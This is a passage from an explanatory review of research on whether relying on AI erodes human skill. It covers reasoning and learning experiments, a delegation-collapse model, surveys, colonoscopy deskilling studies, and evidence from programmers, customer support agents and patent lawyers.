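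They tested the idea in three experiments with 1,372 people. Each participant answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* gives an example of the type: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The correct answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but 100 minutes comes to mind first.

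In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each question. For each question, hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

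People working alone answered 46% of the questions correctly. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. Both access to the chatbot and its errors were randomly assigned, so these differences are causal. The 14-point drop includes questions on which people never opened the chat. If an unopened chatbot makes no difference, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions where people consulted it.

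The 80% figure is harder to interpret because some of the people who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. This classification doesn't distinguish people who didn't think from people who thought about the puzzle and still got it wrong.

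Time pressure and rewards changed the results but didn't remove the effect. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered scores but didn't make people consult the chatbot more often. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others. Their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose from 31% to 46%, but people with the same rewards and no chatbot got 64% right.

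This carelessness had some justification. In the first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it still averaged about 51%, five points more than people without it. People would benefit much more from trusting a chatbot that is usually right. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a superior system can be the best choice. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" but not a complete account of everyday use.

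The experiments also measured only what people did while the chatbot was there. Nobody returned a month later to try the puzzles alone. The experiments therefore show how readily people give up the judgement, but not whether their ability decays. If people behave the same way for months, they will do less of their own reasoning than their hours at the desk suggest, so u in the small model would be lower than they think.

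### What people expect of themselves

People may also stop practising because unaided work starts to feel too slow. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) propose this as one reason participants in their experiments gave up more often after losing access to an AI. People who are used to an AI completing tasks in seconds may come to expect tasks to take less time. Spending twenty minutes on a spreadsheet formula is ordinary for someone who has always written her own, but can seem absurd to someone who usually gets one from an AI in five seconds.

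Liu and colleagues compare this to *hedonic adaptation*, in which people get used to better circumstances until those feel normal. They expect the process to reinforce itself, since each task a person hands over makes the next unaided one feel like more work. She might still have all her skill but be unwilling to use it, at least until disuse weakens it. The idea is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it directly by asking people how long various tasks ought to take, before and after some months of using AI, and comparing their answers with those of people who hadn't used it.

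Liu and colleagues also propose that people find out what they can do by struggling with problems alone and sometimes succeeding. Without that experience, a person may abandon a problem she could have solved. They didn't test this explanation either, though other studies suggest that AI affects how people judge their own knowledge.

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, one participant said their whole team had trusted the AI because "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did". Another was ashamed of having to rely on it. The students may have been right that they knew no more than the AI, but a beginner who always defers to it has no way of finding out when she is no longer a beginner.

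Shaw and Nave found the opposite effect on confidence while the AI was available. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. If these ratings are read as the scores people expected, both groups were overconfident, by about 26 points with the chatbot and 20 without it. In the third experiment, people were still more often right when they felt surer.

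People may also become less likely to admit ignorance. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice made people less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and they don't know whether the effect is as large when it is usually right. If the AI were reliable, giving an answer would often be sensible, but the person would still be repeating the AI's answer and might mistake it for her own knowledge.

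The same person can be too sure of her answers while she has the AI and too quick to give up when she doesn't. Either error would encourage her to delegate, because she sees no problem with the results or no alternative to using the AI.

### A published model of collapse

If losing skill leads people to delegate more, a gradual decline could speed up. Park and colleagues, who are engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, put this loop into two equations:

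dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human capability, D is the share of tasks people delegate, and K is the AI's capability, all between 0 and 1. D̄ is the average level of delegation among other people. The learning rate is α and the forgetting rate is β. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate, and γ and δ respectively set the strength of these effects. The small number ε makes it possible to relearn a skill from nothing.

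In the model, unlike in the worked example, people delegate more as their skill declines. Learning also depends on existing capability, so people who know almost nothing learn very slowly, whereas the novice in the worked example learns fastest at the start. As long as K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes, in which people either keep full capability and delegate nothing or lose all capability and delegate everything.

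Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps. Average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90 and 0.05 when K was 0.95. They call the steepest part of this decline, at a K of about 0.85, a critical threshold. To estimate K for real systems, they divided AI scores on four benchmarks by the scores of human experts. This put GPT-4 just above the threshold, at 0.86, in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in April 2025.

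#### What they fitted to data

Park and colleagues based the forgetting rates on studies of students, endoscopists, GPS users and pilots. For each field, they took one figure for the decline and calculated the rate that would produce it over that period. They acknowledge that the matches don't test the model, because one adjustable rate can match any single figure.

Some of the figures are also doubtful. For pilots, Park and colleagues use a 38% decline over 240 months. The number appears to come from Casner and colleagues' simulator, where six of 16 pilots failed to fly the missed-approach heading. That is a failure rate on one task, and nobody had tested the same pilots 20 years earlier. If Park and colleagues had used the radio-tuning task, which one pilot in 16 got wrong, the forgetting rate would have been about seven times lower. For GPS, they turn a correlation of −0.68 into a decline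 of roughly 30%. But a correlation measures how closely two things vary together, and a strong one is compatible with a tiny decline.

Their larger test uses maths scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. But they measured delegation by internet adoption, which is a very rough substitute, and scores may have fallen for other reasons, such as changes in the curriculum. They also fitted only the equation for capability and treated delegation as a given input. The threshold depends on capability and delegation influencing each other, so even a perfect fit could not show whether the threshold exists.

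#### What they assumed

The form of the equations, the strength of social pressure and the share of tasks that AI can do (70%) are all assumptions. The threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when several of these numbers were varied. It is therefore stable within this family of equations, but people may not behave as the equations assume.

The threshold probably also depends on how capable people are at the start. In the equations without random variation, full capability remains stable until K reaches 1. The threshold at 0.85 appears only in the simulation, where chance can tip people into dependence before K reaches 1. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and have more reason to delegate once the AI is better than they are, which may partly explain why the threshold is slightly above 0.8.

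In Park and colleagues' model, people who delegate fully to AI lose half their capability in about 23 time steps, and recovery is several times slower. Solving the paper's equation shows that people who had lost all capability would need about 92 steps without AI to get back to half, and another of the paper's calculations gives 78. Park and colleagues estimate about 2,000 steps from the same numbers, but they ignore that learning speeds up as capability returns. Their equation therefore doesn't support their claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries without AI to recover.

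They also simulated a rule requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI. With K at 0.90, this nearly doubled final capability, from 0.16 to 0.31. An increase follows from their reasonable assumption that practice maintains skill, but no independent evidence supports the size of the increase.

Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis". The worked example has no such threshold, because its delegation is fixed and its novices learn quickly. Existing data are not enough to tell which account is right. One test would be to take AI away from people who had lost different amounts of skill and follow them for months. If Park and colleagues are right, those who had lost almost all their skill would improve most slowly at first.

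## Reasoning and learning after the AI is taken away

Many experiments make the same comparison as the example of Ana and Ben, although most last minutes rather than months. Researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without AI, and then everyone takes a test unaided. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able and keen at the start, so a clear difference between their test scores is probably an effect of the AI.

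Trattner (2026) uses the term *tool-removal cost* for the immediate drop in a person's score when she loses the AI, and warns in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that this drop doesn't measure loss of skill. Most of these experiments compare using AI with practicing by hand, so they are mainly evidence about never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill in the first place.

### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

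In one of the best-known experiments, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, came out in 2024 and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards the students' grades.

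Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had an open chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. A third set had a guided tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had given the tutor the correct solution to each problem and notes on common mistakes.

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the guided tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with the open chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI. Students who had used the guided tutor scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

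The effects look smaller in marks than in percentages. In the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues report that students without AI averaged 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 on the exam. The open chatbot raised the practice average to about 42 and lowered the exam average to about 27, though the margin of error means the true exam loss could be anywhere from about one point to ten. The guided tutor raised the practice average to about 65 and prevented the exam loss, but its users did not learn measurably more than students with a textbook.

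The open chatbot's mistakes could have misled the students. When Bastani and colleagues gave it each practice problem ten times and asked "What is the answer?", the students' most common message, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors greatly lowered practice scores but had a much weaker connection with exam scores on the matching problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the students learned less mainly because they had used the chatbot as a crutch. That is plausible, but their data don't settle it. For a problem that the chatbot always solved correctly, they estimate an exam loss of 3.5 points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss.

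The students misjudged what they had learned. Those with the open chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done better. Both tools also narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice, so the weakest students appeared to be catching up, but the gap was back to its usual size on the exam.

### Solving fewer problems and skipping more

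Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments, each lasting about a quarter of an hour. Two used fraction problems, and the third used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college admissions test. The researchers used a newer model, GPT-5, and removed the chatbot without warning before the last three problems in each experiment. In the fraction experiments, they gave it the correct solution to every problem, so wrong answers from the chatbot can't explain what they found.

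| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the original fractions experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues wanted people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But someone with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. They removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so the people left in the group without AI were probably already better at fractions.

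When the researchers repeated the experiment, they tested everyone on three easy problems before anyone had AI and used the scores to exclude about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the comparison group a panel of worked examples that disappeared when the chatbot did, so that both groups lost something. The gap in solved problems shrank to six points, which is the better estimate for fractions. The difference in skipping shrank to three points, small enough to be due to chance.

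The evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems. It rests on the flawed fractions experiment and on the reading experiment, where people who had used AI skipped about 20 questions in total and the comparison group skipped a handful. Nobody earned more for a correct answer or lost anything by skipping. Someone who has just watched a chatbot do fractions for ten minutes may see little reason to do three more by hand, but might try harder in an exam that mattered.

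Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so skipping also affects the solve rates. In the repeated fractions experiment, the gap falls from six points to roughly four if we count only the problems people attempted.

At the end of that experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the participants who had used the chatbot how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the comparison group. The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly.

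People chose how to use the chatbot, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it at all, solved 89% of the test problems, 12 percentage points more than the comparison group, although neither group had used AI. Most likely, people who ignore a free chatbot are unusually good at fractions or unusually determined. A similar difference in skill or determination could account for much of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints, and three easy pretest problems could easily have missed it.

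### Putting a price on help

Researchers can partly get around this problem by randomly varying how tempting the AI is to use. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order from five clues. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then in one of three groups for 20 minutes, then alone again. During those 20 minutes, two groups could ask a simulated AI to reveal where one object belonged, and the third had no AI. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request to the AI took away 0.1 points in one AI group and 0.18 in the other.

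Every group got better at the puzzles. People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, people with expensive help by 1.66, and people with cheap help by 1.32. The erosion argument predicts this order, but even if cheap help made no difference, a gap as large as the one between cheap help and no help would appear by chance about one time in ten. Accuracy in the final round was the same in all three groups. People who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none.

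The result may be weak partly because people asked for so little help. Of the 82 who could get help, 33 never asked for it. Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of the time thinking before they asked, while the number of requests made no clear difference. This fits the idea that skill depends on attempting the task, but it is only an association because people chose how long to think.

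Other studies have found no loss. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which a randomly chosen half of 153 students got an AI support system earlier than the rest. While only they had it, their homework scores were about 2.6 points higher. On a midterm without AI, they averaged 70 and the students still waiting for access averaged 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trattner also cites a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it and had no detectable effect afterwards.

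### When AI tutoring improves unaided results

Some AI tutors do leave people better at working alone. In the largest trial of this kind, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes. They encouraged lecturers in subjects such as statistics, forecasting and machine learning to design AI aids for their own courses, and gave them technical support. Some lecturers built coaches that answered a question with another question. Others built practice tutors, or simulated clients whom students had to interview. Most lecturers made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer.

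A random draw decided which classes started at once and which waited a term. Li and colleagues then compared how each class's exam results had changed from earlier years, using only exams that students took without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision. Scores in the classes with AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 63% of it. The margin of error is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59.

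This is good evidence that AI can be part of a course that teaches more, but it is less clear how much the AI contributed. A lecturer who spends weeks designing exercises for her students may teach better whatever software they use, and the trial couldn't separate the effect of her work from that of the AI. It was also too small to show which designs worked. Many students in the waiting classes were probably using ChatGPT on their own, in which case Li and colleagues were comparing planned AI use with unplanned use. A class that used no AI might have done better or worse than either.

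Kestin and colleagues made a more demanding comparison at Harvard, between a specialised AI tutor and a class built around active learning, in which students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports that first-year physics students learned more in less time from the tutor. The students were highly motivated, and the tutor was carefully designed.

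Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, compared 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Bastani's open chatbot caused a loss of 0.19 standard deviations. The losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, while the gains often came from tools that coached the learner. We can't predict the effect of any one tool from an average over such different tools, but the average is evidence against the claim that AI generally makes students learn less.

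Averages like this are also only as reliable as the studies behind them. Futurism's *Lesson Unlearned* reports that Springer Nature retracted an earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies, which had reported large benefits from ChatGPT, because discrepancies undermined confidence in its analysis.

### Surveys of people who use AI

Surveys cover everyday use, which experiments leave out, and several have linked AI with less thinking. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI and routinely used it reported reflecting less on their coursework, caring less about understanding it and thinking less critically. The pattern was stronger among students who liked technology, took risks and felt confident with computers, and it was no weaker among those with more AI experience.

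Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. Those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. Gerlich studied 666 people and found that frequent users of AI tools tended to offload more of their thinking and score lower on measures of critical thinking. Liu and colleagues class both studies as correlational.

None of these surveys can show a decline, because each surveyed people only once. A student who reports little interest in understanding proofs may have lost that interest after a year of using ChatGPT, or she may have started using ChatGPT because she never had it. She may also have taken on too many courses to have time to reflect or work without help.

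Choudhuri and colleagues tested a statistical model in which trust in AI leads to routine use, and routine use weakens students' habits of thought. The model fitted their data, but they had assumed the direction of cause and effect in advance. A model in which students with weaker habits turn to AI might fit about as well. The researchers suspect that routine use and weaker habits reinforce each other, and only repeated measurements of the same students could show which comes first.

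Self-reports are a separate problem because they don't measure what people can do without AI. As with Kemp's figures on mental effort, people who say they think less hard when they use AI are describing their work with it. Someone who compares herself with a fluent chatbot every day might even start to rate her own reasoning lower when it hasn't changed.

### What a single session can't show

Bastani's students and Liu's participants took their tests within minutes of losing the AI. A gap measured that soon may disappear after a night's sleep or a page of exercises, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know how long the gap they found lasts.

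Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 Brazilian undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT for an assignment about artificial intelligence, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT averaged 5.75 out of 10, compared with 6.85 for the others, according to ScienceAlert's *Study finds ChatGPT may help you learn faster but there's a catch*. A single test can't show whether the ChatGPT users had learned less in the first place or forgotten more since, or how much revision they would have needed to catch up.

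Multiplying a five-point loss by the number of lessons would not give a sound estimate of the effect of a year's use. Students might fall further behind each month because new topics build on old ones, or they might notice a bad mark and change how they study.

The most detailed evidence on long-term use comes from an observational study by Strömberg and colleagues. In June 2025 the education bureau of a county in central China asked 26,811 secondary-school students when they had first used generative AI. Strömberg and colleagues matched the answers to up to 30 months of school records and compared students who took up AI with students who never did. After six months with AI, homework scores were 18% higher and an average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Scores on monthly exams taken without AI had hardly changed after the first month but were 20% lower after six months. Losses on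 the high-stakes entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size of 18% for college and 24% for high school.

These figures measure the effect of AI only if the students who took it up would otherwise have kept pace with those who didn't. If a boy downloads a chatbot because he has given up on school, for example, his marks would have fallen anyway. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* points out that the loss on monthly exams, 1.4 standard deviations, is extraordinarily large. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging over many subjects narrows the spread of scores, which inflates this figure, and that the loss is about half as large by the more usual measure. That is still more than three times the loss in Bastani's experiment, though the two are similar as a percentage of the average score. Some of the gap probably reflects other differences between the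 students.

About four fifths of the AI users finished their homework faster than even the fastest students without AI, which suggests that the AI was doing it for them. These users account for most of the exam losses. Those who spent as long on homework as everyone else got similar exam scores to students without AI. Losses grew with each student's exposure, but across the school population the effect of five months' use shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers were adapting.

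American data suggest the same, though they don't show which students used AI. According to FutureEd, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* mainly compares maths problems that students can easily hand to a chatbot, such as word problems, with those they can't, such as graphing problems. After ChatGPT's release, the odds of a student answering a word problem correctly in a supervised exam fell by roughly a quarter, but performance on graphing problems didn't fall. If the pandemic or phones had weakened students' maths in general, performance on both should have fallen.

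Researchers know least about whether a loss on one task carries over to others. Bastani's exam problems closely matched the practice problems, and one of the three test problems in Liu's fractions experiments was an exact repeat. Gains can also be narrow. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built an AI tutor into a maths programme that students could finish only by mastering each exercise. The students made marginal gains on a later test, mostly on material they had practised. None of these tests measured the kind of judgement Eisikovits worries about, such as deciding whom to hire.

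The Chinese records contain one hint that losses in one subject might spread to others. Students there said they used AI most for maths and English, but their marks fell furthest in social science subjects, particularly politics and geography. Relying on AI in one subject may have weakened study habits that they needed in the others. Or social science homework may be easier to hand over to AI completely, so that less frequent use did more damage. The pattern could also appear if the students who took up AI were losing interest in school as a whole.

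## Doctors, programmers and other professionals

Most experiments on learning test for never-skilling. Research on professionals has to look for never-skilling in newcomers, but also for deskilling in experts, because a doctor with decades of practice already has skills to lose. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence supporting this fear comes from colonoscopy.

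### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if not removed. A common measure of endoscopists' performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

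Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected polyps on the screen while the doctor works. Because the centres were part of a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers see how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

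Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Given the margin of error, the fall could plausibly be as small as about 2 percentage points or as large as about 10, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. If the AI caused the fall, then in about one of every 17 patients they examined, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation. These doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and people with 28 years of practice don't forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software's marks might also search less widely when working without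 it. She would have lost a habit of attention, which she could probably recover sooner than a forgotten skill.

### Other explanations for the fall

Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The total workload may not have risen as much, because the doctors were no longer doing the screening. But the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for polyps, so they couldn't check whether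 the doctors were rushing.

The results from AI days add to the doubt. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had without it in the autumn. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the patients had been similar, the doctors as skilled as before and the software as helpful as in those trials, the rate on AI days should have been around 36%. One possible reason it wasn't is that the winter patients had fewer adenomas. Another is that the doctors had become less careful, with or without AI.

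Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same numbers, which is that randomised trials may overstate how much AI helps doctors. The AI seems to add 3 points compared with AI-free days that winter, but to subtract 3 compared with the autumn. Randomised trials make the first comparison, which exaggerates the benefit if using AI makes doctors worse on the days they don't have it.

Critics have also pointed out that other measures showed no statistically significant fall, which Margondai and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is nearly the same proportion as the drop in the detection rate, but the estimate was less precise. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed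 at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. This is somewhat reassuring for patients, although there were too few of these growths to rule out a sizeable change.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest. Some of those with high starting rates may just have had an unusually good autumn and then returned to normal (regression to the mean).

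In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden stretches of the bowel wall. They call this *skill reallocation* and believe the study shows it happening. But the study didn't measure how well doctors did those other tasks. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

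### Whether the software helps at all

It may seem odd that doctors would come to depend on the software if it doesn't improve detection. Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested a similar product for three months at Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit (*Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*). The detection rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% beforehand, and it hardly changed at five other units that had no AI. The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, although Margondai and colleagues call it a randomised trial. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* describes a trial that did randomise patients, and it also found almost no difference among the 497 it analysed (38.4% with AI and 37.7% without).

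A much larger study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), found a benefit. Randomly chosen hospitals and clinics for US veterans received AI before the others. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites without it.

Even a finding that AI had no benefit would be weak evidence about deskilling, because doctors can become careless with a tool that doesn't help them. Ladabaum and colleagues worried that their endoscopists had examined the bowel less thoroughly because they trusted the AI to catch whatever they missed. Such carelessness could have cancelled out a real benefit from the software. Researchers would have to test the same doctors without the AI to find out, but neither Ladabaum and colleagues nor Dominitz and colleagues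 did this.

### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did run such a test in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp they judged to be at least 5 mm across.

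| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse after the AI than before it. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain of 4 points disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each procedure. Three doctors with below-average rates had done very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall figure.

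For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the study can't rule out a moderate loss. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention and so had little reason to change how they searched. Leaving out polyps under 5 mm could also hide a loss, if those are the ones a less careful doctor misses.

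Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the AI had only made doctors less attentive, their attention could have recovered once it was gone. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain a result from Japan. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at finding adenomas. The study covered only one hospital, and the research team included developers of the software, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes. Over three years, doctors could also have improved for other reasons, which could have hidden a small loss.

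One study found a decline, for which there are several rival explanations, and two found no decline. This is weak evidence that AI makes expert endoscopists worse, and weaker evidence that any loss lasts. The studies also cover a fairly mild form of delegation, since an endoscopist with AI still steers the camera, looks at the screen and decides what to remove, whereas the accountants and airline pilots discussed earlier had handed over whole procedures for years.

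### Programmers learning something new

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and concludes that inexperienced endoscopists find more adenomas while they are using AI. It does not show whether trainees who learn with AI perform well without it. The Norwegian study can't show this either, because it had no group of beginners who trained without AI over the same months.

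In a more direct test, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, randomly divided 52 software engineers into two groups and gave them a basic coding task. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that the task involved a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and one group also had an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on what they had learned. Scientific American reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%.

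Participants were randomly assigned, so the AI probably caused most of this gap, but with about 26 people in each group, the gap's exact size is uncertain. They took the quiz right after the task, so the gap may not have lasted. They were new to the library but not to programming. Complete beginners might lose more because they have less background knowledge to rely on.

The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. One likely reason is that people who get working code from an AI miss the practice of making mistakes and working out what went wrong. Diagnosing errors is also the skill a programmer most needs when checking what an AI has written.

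Yao reports that engineers in the AI group who asked for explanations still learned the library, but those who had the AI write or debug the code scored far lower. As in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, people chose how to use the AI, so the engineers who asked for explanations may have been more skilled to begin with. To test this, researchers would have to assign some engineers to an assistant that only explains and others to one that writes the code.

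### Customer support and the outages

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found more encouraging results among 5,172 customer support agents at a company that was introducing an AI assistant, which suggested replies during live chats. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that the assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

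When the AI assistant stopped working, Yao writes, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. If they had only been copying its suggestions, their speed should have dropped back to its earlier level. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the company's best ones, which suggests that they had picked up techniques from the assistant.

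These agents look like the Ana in the earlier example who scores 70 without her translator. The evidence is less certain than a randomised trial's, because the researchers couldn't schedule the outages or choose who was working during them. Agents also get faster with experience, so the result depends on how well the researchers separated the learning due to the AI from what agents would have learned anyway. The evidence comes from one kind of work at one company.

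Tsipursky suggests that what people do with the AI's advice explains why these agents learned when Shen and Tamkin's engineers learned less. An agent reads a suggestion, perhaps changes it, sees how the customer reacts and soon has another chance to try it. Someone who pastes in a complete solution may never find out why it works. Nobody has tested this explanation, and there is a simpler one. An agent can remember and reuse a phrase that calms an angry customer, but the principles behind a working program are harder to pick up.

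### Who learns and who doesn't

Averages can hide opposite effects on different people. Yao describes a three-month experiment by David Autor and colleagues in which AI improved the quality of patent lawyers' drafts. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but their scores were more often either good or poor than those of juniors who hadn't. Autor and colleagues think the AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

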